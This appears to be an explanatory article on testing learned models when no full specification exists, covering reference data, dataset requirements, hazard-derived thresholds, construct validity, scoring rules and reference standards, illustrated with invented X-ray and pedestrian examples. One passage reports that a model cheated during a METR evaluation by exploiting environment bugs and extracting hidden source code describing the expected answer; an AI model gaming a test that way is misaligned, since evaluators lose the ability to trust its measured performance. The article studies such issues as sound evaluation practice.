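# Testing learned models against reference data and calibration checks when no specification can be written

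## Why learned models are tested on examples instead of against a specification

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Its makers choose a general structure, such as a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples. People build programs this way when they can recognise a right answer but cannot write rules that produce it, such as rules for deciding whether a shape in a camera image is a pedestrian, whether a chest X-ray shows tuberculosis, or whether a reply to a question is helpful. For the same reason, they have no specification to check the finished program against, as engineers normally would. Testers instead use reference data, a collection of cases with accepted answers, and count how often the model agrees with them. If the model also states probabilities, they check its calibration, that is, whether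 about 80% of the cases it rates at 80% turn out true.

### What a specification does

In the strict sense, a specification states which outputs are correct for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tried. For a routine that sorts a list of numbers, two conditions are enough, whatever the list's length. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times, and no number may be smaller than the one before it.

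A tester can use the two conditions to find awkward inputs to test, such as an empty list, a list of equal numbers, or a list already in order. A computer can check every result against the conditions, so nobody has to inspect the output. A programmer can also try to prove that the code meets them for all inputs, which is called formal verification.

TimSort shows why such a proof is worth attempting. It was the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, and de Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services running it well into the billions. When de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) tried to prove the Java version correct in *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, they failed because it contained a bug that could make it crash. They worked out the conditions that cause the crash, wrote a repaired version and proved that it does not contain this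 bug, which no number of successful runs could have shown.

Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish between describing what a task should accomplish and describing how to check a proposed solution. In "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation provides both descriptions, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it for x. For many tasks that people give to language models, both descriptions are vague, and a human ends up judging the output.

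### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

Detecting pedestrians is the standard example of a task that engineers cannot fully specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) compares the requirement to detect all obstacles within 10 metres with the requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres. Engineers can define an obstacle precisely and program its detection with distance sensors such as radar. For pedestrians, Salay and Czarnecki try out partial rules. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out people who use a wheelchair, are missing an arm or have their head hidden from view. Anything eight feet tall or more is almost certainly not a pedestrian, but neither are most shorter things. Each rule classifies some images and leaves many others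 undecided. The rules also depend on words like "leg" and "torso", which are about as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is.

Rules of this sort make up a partial specification, which states some properties that correct outputs must have but does not fix the outputs. Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to write as many of these rules as they can. But in an earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) doubt that anyone could ever complete the list. They suggest that perceiving such categories may be "inherently unspecifiable", citing evidence that rules capture human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest. They see this as the reason to use a learned model, and would have engineers write an ordinary program where a full specification exists.

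### The test oracle problem

Without a specification, testers also lose their usual way of recognising a failure. A test oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct, and the difficulty of getting one is called the test oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. They also recall an extreme form of the problem, in which people write a program because they do not know the answer.

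Any passer-by can serve as the oracle for pedestrian recognition by judging whether an image shows a pedestrian, but testers have no procedure that does the same for every image a car might encounter. Recognizing tuberculosis on an X-ray is harder to check, because even a specialist may not be able to tell from the image whether the patient has it, so the accepted answer has to come from somewhere else.

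A reference set is an old kind of oracle. Howden's 1981 survey, as quoted by the software-testing site DevelopSense, lists tables and hand-calculated values among the forms an oracle can take. Unlike a specification, a table of answers covers only the cases in it. It can also be wrong. Barr and colleagues reserve the term "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and say that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A tester using a fallible oracle can make either of the mistakes described in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*: a miss, which is passing a program that did something wrong, or a false alarm, which is failing one that behaved properly. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) notes that even if each answer is right, data serving as the oracle may misrepresent the problem as a whole, for instance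 when the sample is biased.

### Three sets of data, and what a score guarantees

Developers of learned models split their data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model. They hold back a development set, which machine-learning papers often call the validation set, to choose between versions of the model. They keep the test set out of all training and selection and use it for the final measurement.

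Model makers separate training, development and test data because a model can fit accidental details of whatever data shaped it. This is obvious for the training set but harder to notice for the development set. Seca notes that the more settings the makers try, the more likely it is that one of them will fit the development set perfectly. He recommends keeping some data unseen for one final test.

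In an invented example, a model reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Nobody can write a rule over pixel values that identifies diseased lungs, so the makers test the model on a reference set of 2,000 X-rays, 200 of them with disease. The accepted answers come from a procedure called the reference standard, such as a laboratory test or a panel of experts. The model flags 186 of the 200 diseased cases, which gives a sensitivity of 93% (the share of true cases that a model flags). It wrongly flags 180 of the 1,800 healthy ones, which gives a specificity of 90% (the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged). The model meets the acceptance criterion that the makers set before the test, which required a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85% for approval.

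What have they learned about it? Let *D* stand for the source of the cases, *f* for the model, and *x* and *y* for an X-ray and its accepted answer. Let the loss *L* be 1 when *f*(*x*) differs from *y* and 0 when they agree. The makers would like to know the model's true error rate on the source,

*R* = the expected value of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) for a case drawn from *D*,

and the test gives them an estimate of it from *n* cases,

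*R̂* = (1/*n*) × the sum of *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*) over those cases.

If the *n* cases are independent random draws from *D*, and nobody used them to build *f*, then *R̂* equals *R* on average and tends to get closer to it as *n* grows. The same is true of sensitivity when the draws are limited to diseased cases, and of specificity when they are limited to healthy ones. A score on held-back data is therefore evidence of average performance on further cases from the same source, subject to sampling error, but not of performance on a particular patient or on X-rays from another hospital. Two models with the same score can even behave differently on cases from other sources, which is called underspecification.

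Salay and colleagues also point out that even a perfectly accurate *R* may differ from the error rate users experience, because *R* is an average over an unlimited number of cases, while a system in use handles a finite number.

### Can test data serve as the specification?

Some engineers have proposed giving the test set a larger role. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) begin by criticizing the usual practice of splitting one collection of data into a training set and a test set. The two sets resemble each other, but developers either don't know how closely the sets match the data the system will meet in operation or assume that the match is close.

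They would reverse the order. The makers and their client first describe the environment in which the system will work and agree what the test data must contain. The test data, collected to match, act as the requirements specification. The training data act as the design specification, since engineers cannot design the numbers inside a network but can design what it learns from. (For simplicity they leave the development set out.) Their illustration is a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles, with a required error rate for each combination of weather and time of day:

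| Condition | Share of the data | Pedestrians taken for vehicles | Vehicles taken for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, day | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Fine, night | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Rain, day | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Rain, night | 10% | 15% | 15% |

The figures are made up for illustration. They differ between rows because priorities change with conditions. Missing a pedestrian counts for more on a fine day, when many are out, while vehicles take priority on rainy nights. Setting figures for each row improves on a single score because a model that fails in the rain at night fails the test, even though such cases are only a tenth of the data. The assumptions about the environment are also written down, so somebody can check later whether the roads still match them.

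Salay and Czarnecki had taken a less hopeful view a year earlier, when they examined ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. The standard rests on the assumption that engineers have completely specified each component's safety requirements and can check the work against them. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the possible inputs, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite number of cases. They also argue that training is not verification, because the procedure itself makes the model agree with the training examples. The model is "correct by construction" with respect to those examples, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow.

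They also estimated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply if either the specification or the model's interpretability were missing. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged over the standard's four risk levels. Without a specification, but with a model people can interpret, the weighted share was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. With a specification, but a model nobody can interpret, it was 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. Testing therefore loses about half its methods when the specification is missing, but very few when the model is opaque. Many neural networks lack both a specification and interpretability. The two researchers did not score that combination, but its shares can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. All these figures rest on the researchers'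 own judgement of which methods apply, and they do not measure how much less safe a system becomes.

Kuwajima and colleagues also made a count, against a general standard for software quality, and their result looks much milder. They paired 366 components of quality measures with four weaknesses of learned models and found only 20 of the 1,464 pairings affected. But one of the quantities that testers can no longer determine is the number of incorrect functions, and finding those is close to the main purpose of a test. They can't count them because there are so many kinds of pedestrian that nobody can say unambiguously what the functions are.

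Salay and Czarnecki write about training data and Kuwajima and colleagues about test data, but most of Salay and Czarnecki's objections apply to both. Incompleteness applies fully, because a test set is also finite. The worry about representativeness applies whenever both sets come from one collection, although the proposal of Kuwajima and colleagues is aimed at this problem and should help as far as the makers foresee the conditions of use. Test data are also subject to Salay and Czarnecki's warnings that inputs drift over time and that dangerous situations are often rare, so even representative data contain few of them. Their point about "correct by construction" does not apply to test data, because the model never saw the test cases. Its agreement with them is therefore evidence, provided that nobody used them to choose or adjust the model.

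One remaining difference is what counts as a fault. The table above allows a model to miss one pedestrian in ten on a fine day, without determining which one. Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262 more strictly. On their reading, a low rate of random failure is acceptable in hardware because nobody can eliminate it, but engineers can eliminate software errors on known inputs, so every failure on the test set is serious and needs its own assessment. It seems fairest to say that the table specifies the test and its pass mark, but not the model's outputs.

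In practice, the two sides recommend similar work. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers write the strongest partial specification they can and set requirements for the data, including better representation of riskier inputs.

### What examples cannot supply

The most obvious drawback of testing on examples is that it doesn't cover untried inputs. Two kinds of weather and two times of day make four conditions, and adding snow, fog, road types and clothing quickly multiplies them. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision alone, and note that the number of combinations explodes when testers try to cover them. Even a test set with an example for every combination would leave countless images within each one untested.

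Testing on examples also cannot establish how badly a model might fail in the worst case, which Kuwajima and colleagues stress matters more than the average in safety-critical work. Image models can misread a picture with high confidence after a change too slight for a person to notice. Ordinary test data do not include such altered pictures, so testers have to construct them deliberately. An average can also conceal more ordinary failures. The invented X-ray model missed 14 of the 200 diseased cases. Its sensitivity would be 93% whether those 14 were scattered at random or were every patient in the set with a particular form of the disease.

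The third loss is a trace from each hazard to a requirement. Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards, set a safety goal for each, refine the goals into software requirements and file the test results under those requirements. With the resulting document, called a safety case, an inspector can trace a danger, such as a car not braking for a person in a wheelchair, to the evidence that the makers dealt with it. Salay and colleagues agree that engineers can state the requirement "identify pedestrians" for a learned model and trace it to hazards. Below that requirement there are only images, and whether any of them shows a wheelchair depends on who collected them. Similarly, if the doctors using the X-ray model most fear missing a case in a child, a sensitivity of 93% is relevant to that fear only if somebody decided beforehand that the test set should include children, and how many.

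## Stating what the reference data must stand for

The makers must decide many things before anyone collects an X-ray, such as whether to include children, so their first step is to write down what the reference data must stand for. For the invented X-ray model, this document would cover six matters.

1. The intended use: the model reads chest X-rays of patients who come to a clinic with a persistent cough, and a doctor orders a laboratory test for everyone it flags.
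2. The operating conditions: the clinics, X-ray machines and groups of patients that the model will meet.
3. The harmful errors: a missed case leaves a patient untreated and able to infect others, while a false alarm costs a healthy person an unnecessary laboratory test.
4. The required performance in each condition: children may need a figure of their own, much as Kuwajima and colleagues set separate error rates for fine days and rainy nights.
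5. The scoring rule: which outputs count as right, and what the testers do with awkward cases, such as an X-ray that the model rejects as too blurred to read.
6. The acceptance criteria: a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%.

Data collectors who don't know that age matters may not record it, and then nobody can report a result for children. People who have seen the results can also persuade themselves to accept a pass mark that the model happens to meet. Both problems are much easier to prevent beforehand than to fix later.

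### Requirements for the data

The makers of the X-ray model can specify the data even though nobody can write a full specification of the model's outputs. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), written by people at railway, aerospace and car companies, describes how to write such a document, which it calls a dataset requirement specification. Its example is a camera system that reads the light signals beside a railway track, a job that train drivers do now. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the same industry working group, lists specifiability and the quality and representativeness of data among seven main challenges in certifying learned systems.

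Picard and colleagues want a dataset to have validity, completeness, representativeness and innocuity. Validity means that every pair of input and answer agrees with what the system is meant to do, so an image labelled "red" must show a red signal. Somebody has to check each pair. A person can check a railway signal by looking at the picture, but for tuberculosis the check depends on the reference standard, which can be wrong.

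A dataset is complete if it covers all the conditions the makers can foresee in the system's working life, and representative if the features that matter occur in it as often as they do in reality. Since the possible images are endless, completeness can only mean sampling them well, and the makers first have to decide which features matter. Some follow from the system's requirements, so "day and night" becomes a range of light levels or heights of the sun. Others come from experience. Drivers know, for example, that speed and changes of contrast make a signal harder to read. But a feature that makes no difference to a driver, such as temperature, may affect a learned model, and the model may not exist yet when the engineers write the document. Picard and colleagues therefore propose following the light from the signal to the camera's sensor and asking at each point what could alter the image.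 This adds track tilt, camera vibration and rain to the list.

Innocuity means that the data express nothing beyond the intended function, or that the makers can show that anything else in the data is harmless. If all the diseased X-rays came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, a model could score well by recognising the hospital.

Picard and colleagues also want the check for each requirement to be planned before the dataset is built, because a check may need information that nobody would otherwise record. To check whether the images cover the required sun heights, for example, a program needs the time and place of every photograph, so the camera has to record both. The program then sorts the images by sun height and compares the result with the required distribution, and no category may be off by more than 10%. This work takes experts in the application, in the recording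 equipment and in machine learning. Picard and colleagues call the common habit of using off-the-shelf data bad practice.

A short draft for the X-ray model might look like this:

| Property | Requirement | Check planned in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Every X-ray has an answer from the reference standard that the makers named beforehand. | A second person compares each answer with the original laboratory or panel record. |
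| Completeness | The set includes every clinic, type of machine and patient group in the intended use, children among them. | A program counts the X-rays by clinic, machine and age, so the collectors record all three. |
| Representativeness | Each group has about the same share of the set as of the clinics' patients, and the makers justify any exception. | The program compares the shares with clinic records and lists those outside an agreed tolerance. |
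| Innocuity | Diseased and healthy X-rays come from the same clinics and machines and carry no marks that reveal the answer. | The program compares the sources of the two groups, and an inspector looks for marks in a random sample. |

The invented set may already need an exception, because 200 of its 2,000 X-rays show tuberculosis and fewer than one in ten of the clinics' patients may have the disease. Picard and colleagues accept such an exception if the makers can justify it, for reasons such as safety or the need for a finer analysis of performance. Here the makers could argue that a set with only a handful of diseased cases would give a poor estimate of sensitivity.

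### From a hazard to a pass mark

The draft does not explain why the sensitivity should be 90% rather than 80% or 99%. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how engineers can derive such figures from a hazard. It complements AMLAS, guidance on assuring learned components. In its example, a car stays in the middle of a highway lane using a model that finds lane markings in camera images.

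They start with the danger that the car leaves its lane, and require the chance of leaving the safe part of the road to stay below one in 100 million per hour. From this they derive a requirement for the car's perception system, whose estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then use this requirement to set three thresholds for the model: accuracy of at least 0.889, recall (also called sensitivity) above 0.910, and precision, the share of its detections that are real lane markings, above 0.995.

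Missing a lane marking in one frame does little harm because the car can extrapolate from earlier frames, but a long run of misses can cause it to drive off the road, so the requirement limits consecutive misses. An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish isolated misses from long runs. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore have engineers state, for each requirement on the component, the context, the metric, the threshold, the number of inputs over which it applies, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence.

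Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that accuracy should be at least 0.973, under some conservative assumptions about how errors build up from frame to frame. They then settled on 0.889 after weighing other safeguards in the car and the results of validation, and they leave the full derivation to later work. The final figure is therefore partly a judgement and less exact than its three decimal places suggest, but readers can see where the judgement came in and ask whether the other safeguards justify it.

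The engineers also attach each requirement to a part of the operating conditions, such as sunshine or rain, because the same error can do far more harm in some circumstances than in others. For example, failing to detect a pedestrian in the car's path can kill, while failing to detect one on the pavement may not matter. To keep the number of combinations manageable, the engineers leave out attributes they judge irrelevant to the model. Shahbeigi and colleagues would perhaps leave out ambient temperature, but Picard and colleagues warn that a learned model may be sensitive to it. Nobody can settle this in general, so it is sensible to follow Shahbeigi and colleagues' advice to record every excluded attribute. Somebody can then reconsider temperature if the model later fails in the cold.

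### What to achieve and how to check it

The six matters in the makers' document include both kinds of specification that Stoica and colleagues distinguish. The intended use and the required performance are a statement specification, which describes what the task should accomplish. The scoring rule is a solution specification, which describes how to check an output. In ordinary software, a product requirements document is a statement specification, and a set of tests with known answers is a solution specification. Engineers need both, because a clear account of the goal does not prevent mistakes in carrying it out.

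A chatbot's makers can write down part of the check even when the task is as vague as being helpful to customers. Stoica and colleagues recall a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a late-model car for $1, and an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds. The airline had to honour what its chatbot had promised. They suggest requiring any offer to be above a minimum price, and comparing each answer with the airline's policies. A tester can apply both rules to any number of conversations, though neither defines good customer service.

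### Requirements that nobody wrote down

However, somebody had to think of the minimum price, and developers overlook many such requirements. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what language models do when their instructions, or prompt, leave out a requirement. In one example, a travel assistant's developer specifies its tone and tasks but forgets to ask for reminders about visas.

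The researchers used three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they gathered possible requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming by a language model and from an analysis of errors that models had made. Three annotators then picked the important ones, which left 20 per task. Each prompt in the main experiment stated only 10 of the 20. Small programs or another language model checked whether the outputs met each requirement. The researchers reviewed a sample of the language model's results by hand and agreed with 95.6% of them.

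In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only to some inputs. A warning about the weather is a conditional requirement, since only some trips call for one. The models did worst on the requirements that a developer is least likely to notice in a handful of examples.

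The models also met unstated requirements less consistently across versions. When Yang and colleagues switched versions within a model family, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt had not asked for it, a drop that a developer testing only stated requirements would have missed.

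Yang and colleagues also calculated how many outputs a developer must read to discover a missing requirement. Let *p* be the chance that a single output reveals it. This is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, times the share of those on which the model violates it, times the chance that the reader notices. The chance that *N* independent outputs all fail to reveal it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For a 95% chance of discovery, that number must be no more than 0.05, which gives

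*N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

Suppose that the requirement applies to 20% of inputs, that the model violates it in half of those, and that the developer notices every violation. Then *p* = 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 and *N* ≥ 28.4, so the developer has to read 29 outputs. If the developer notices only half of the violations, the number rises to 59. The developer would have to do this for each requirement, and again after each change to the model or the prompt. Outputs from 29 similar requests would not be enough, because the formula assumes that the requests are independent.

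Putting every conceivable requirement into the prompt can make a model follow each one less reliably. Models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 at once the rate was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. The tester's list can grow without this problem. Yang and colleagues recommend checking all known requirements whenever the model or prompt changes, including those the developer chose to leave out of the prompt. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may well guess more unstated requirements and follow longer lists, but a developer still has to check whether they do.

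### Criteria that change during grading

Reading outputs can also change people's minds about what they want. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen proposed checks that matched their marks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria.

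Two participants, for instance, wanted the model to extract only proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

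Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and it makes it hard to fix the criteria before collecting data. One way to deal with it is to grade a trial batch, revise the criteria, and then fix them before grading fresh cases. One participant suggested something similar, that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve the problem, because their participants were adapting the criteria to the particular model's outputs. They compare this to courts of law, which keep revising their standards as new cases arrive.

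The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour, so it can show that criteria drift happens but not how common it is. Adding a criterion after meeting a new failure makes a test stricter, while changing "all" to "most" makes it easier to pass. The person who proposes the looser wording may have learned something about the task or may just have got used to the model's mistakes. If testers record each change with its reason and regrade the earlier cases, others have a chance to tell which it was.

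### Whether the score supports the claim

Even with stable criteria, a test can measure something other than what its makers claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so they infer it from answers to questions. The makers of benchmarks (public tests for comparing models) face the same difficulty with abilities like "reasoning".

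In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. In each article, their 29 expert reviewers looked at the phenomenon the benchmark should measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task and the claim the researchers make from the score. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the accepted one.

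The reviewers found weaknesses in almost every article. The phenomenon was defined in 78.2% of articles, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions came from easily obtained data in 12.3%, and some did in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These counts depend on judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

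Bean and colleagues use the American mathematics exam AIME to show how convenient data can mislead. Students sit the exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses these problems has the same limitation, and a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers. To avoid this, they recommend defining the phenomenon precisely, stating what the definition excludes, measuring its components separately, and sampling test items from the whole range of the task.

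One of the reviewers' co-authors has since tried to measure construct validity. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis posted online in February 2026, Kearns (2025) looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain many models' scores on many tests. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, but when researchers apply it to language models, the main "ability" they find tends to be a stand-in for the model's size. Computer scientists predict scores from size, but their methods ignore measurement error and fit the quirks of the particular tests. Kearns combines the two approaches, so that size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, his model predicted scores on tests that had not been used to fit it more accurately than the computer scientists' approach did,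 and it removed the factor that mostly reflected size.

This is progress towards knowing which tests measure the same thing, but it needs results from many models on many tests, so it offers little to the makers of a single X-ray reader. Predicting one benchmark from others also does not establish that any of them predicts performance in practice. The makers can still usefully ask what a high score shows, which is a more modest question about construct validity. If the accepted answers come from a panel of radiologists, a high score supports the claim that the model agrees with radiologists. The makers need further evidence to claim that it finds tuberculosis.

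### Scoring rules and test conditions

Two results from 2026 show how much a score can depend on decisions that readers seldom see. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated during the test, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

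METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When METR discarded the attempts with cheating, it got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the same attempts as successes gave a figure above 270 hours. Having a standard rule in advance kept METR from choosing among the three figures after the fact, but it considers none of them a robust measurement. The testers of the X-ray model face a smaller version of this choice with blurred images. They can count a rejected image as an error, leave it out, or treat it as a correct request for a new X-ray, and the sensitivity will depend on which they choose.

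Test conditions can matter just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two headline scores for the same model on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The scores differ mainly because ARC Prize used two different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). The standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The headline runs also used different reasoning-effort settings, but with both at maximum, the scores were still 62.7% and 98.6%.

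According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and the other shows what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had recommended testing models with the settings that customers use. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two features switched on. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its recommendation is reasonable for a buyer who will use those settings. Someone comparing several companies' models has more reason to prefer the standard harness.

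Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other answers neither question. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the same comparison without that caveat.

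The X-ray model should be tested under the conditions of its intended use. Picard and colleagues recommend recording test data with equipment as close as possible to what the system will use in operation, and justifying any difference. If the clinics will compress their X-rays before sending them to the model, the testers should compress theirs in the same way and report the compression next to the score.

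## Collecting the cases and establishing the right answers

Once the requirements are written down, the testers have to collect real cases and find an accepted answer for each. Mistakes in either job are easy to overlook, because a score based on badly chosen cases or wrong answers looks like any other score.

### Choosing the cases

The simplest way to collect test cases is to draw them at random from the population the model will be used on. For the invented X-ray model, the testers could randomly select from last year's patients with a persistent cough. They could then estimate how well the model works for the average patient at those clinics, including figures that depend on how common the disease is, such as the share of flagged patients who have it. But a random sample contains few rare cases. If 3% of the patients are children and 5% of those children have tuberculosis, a random sample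 of 2,000 contains about three children with the disease, which is far too few to judge how well the model detects tuberculosis in children.

Testers who need a figure for each group can sample by condition instead. They divide the cases into groups, such as age bands or kinds of weather, and draw a chosen number at random from each. To recover the overall average, they weight each group's result *r* by the group's share of real use, *w*:

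overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

An example with invented results uses the four driving conditions of Kuwajima and colleagues. The testers photograph 500 pedestrians in each condition, and the model misses 25% of them on rainy nights and 5% in each of the other conditions. Pooling all 2,000 pictures gives a miss rate of 10%. But rainy nights make up only a tenth of the driving, so the rate on the road would be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. The testers need a source for these weights, such as traffic counts. If the weights are wrong, the overall rate is wrong too, but the rates for each condition are unaffected.

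Reweighting works only if the cases in each group are drawn at random. Medical researchers often take known patients from one place and known healthy people from another, an approach called a case-control design. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection*, a review of tests for a mosquito-borne disease, warns that this design can exaggerate accuracy. With X-rays, for example, patients on a tuberculosis ward tend to have advanced disease, and healthy volunteers lack the pneumonia and old scars that make a coughing patient's X-ray hard to read, so the model is tested on easy cases of both kinds.

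Some cases are so rare and dangerous that testers have to look for them deliberately, such as early tuberculosis in a child or a lung partly hidden behind a pacemaker. One failure on such a case proves that the model has a weakness, but thirty successes are harder to interpret because nobody knows how hand-picked cases compare with those seen at a clinic. Hand-picked cases therefore support claims about particular dangers but not about error rates, and testers should report them separately from the average.

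The clinics' own routine can also bias the sample. Because doctors order a laboratory test for everyone the model flags, testers who later gather cases from the clinics' records will find results for those patients and hardly any for the rest. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this partial verification bias, and notes that leaving out the untested patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. The cases the model missed are among those untested patients. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles on testing without perfect answers and counted 51 statistical methods for handling such missing results. If the makers plan ahead, they can take the simpler approach of sending a random tenth of the unflagged patients for the laboratory test too and counting each of them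 ten times.

### Where the right answers come from

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that error-free reference standards are rare. Testers therefore usually have to choose among imperfect ones.

| Source | For tuberculosis | Main weakness | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | The testers look up who received a diagnosis in the following months. | It is slow, some patients disappear from the records, and others catch the disease after the X-ray. | The model finds disease that later becomes evident. |
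| Independent measurement | A laboratory tests a sputum sample from the same week. | It is expensive, and a sample can miss the bacteria. | The model agrees with the laboratory. |
| Expert panel with adjudication | Several radiologists read each X-ray separately, and a senior colleague settles disagreements. | The panel may overlook the same cases as the model. | The model agrees with careful expert opinion. |
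| Single annotator | One radiologist reads each X-ray once. | Nobody can tell which readings are wrong. | The model agrees with that radiologist. |

An imperfect reference standard can make a model's score too low or too high. If the reference's errors are unrelated to the model's, they mostly lower the score. For example, when a sputum sample misses the bacteria, a correct flag is counted as a false alarm. If the reference and the model tend to err on the same patients, those shared errors are counted as correct answers and the score is too high. This can happen when a model trained on radiologists' readings is tested against a panel of radiologists, since the model and the panel may both miss disease that barely shows on an X-ray.

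Comparisons between two models may be less vulnerable to an imperfect reference. In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, such a reference strongly biased the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. That could happen if only one of two X-ray models had learned from the panel's readings.

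Testers can also combine several imperfect sources by a fixed rule, for instance by counting a patient as diseased if either the laboratory test or a later diagnosis is positive. The rule must exclude the model's own output, or the model would be checked partly against itself. Latent class analysis, a statistical method, treats each patient's true state as unknown and estimates the accuracy of all the tests at once from how their results coincide. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that versions of it with different assumptions about shared errors can all fit the data well and still give different estimates of sensitivity, so testers still have to judge which errors the tests share.

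The people who establish the right answers should not see the model's output. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, a critique of research on how police officers recognise drug use, explains that knowing the result of one test can bias a subjective reading of the other towards it. For example, a radiologist who knows that the model flagged an X-ray will probably look harder for a shadow.

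### When annotators disagree

With two or more annotators, testers can measure agreement, but the plain share of matching answers is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose that two radiologists each call 10% of X-rays diseased, and that they agree on 90% of all X-rays. Two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would already agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

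κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

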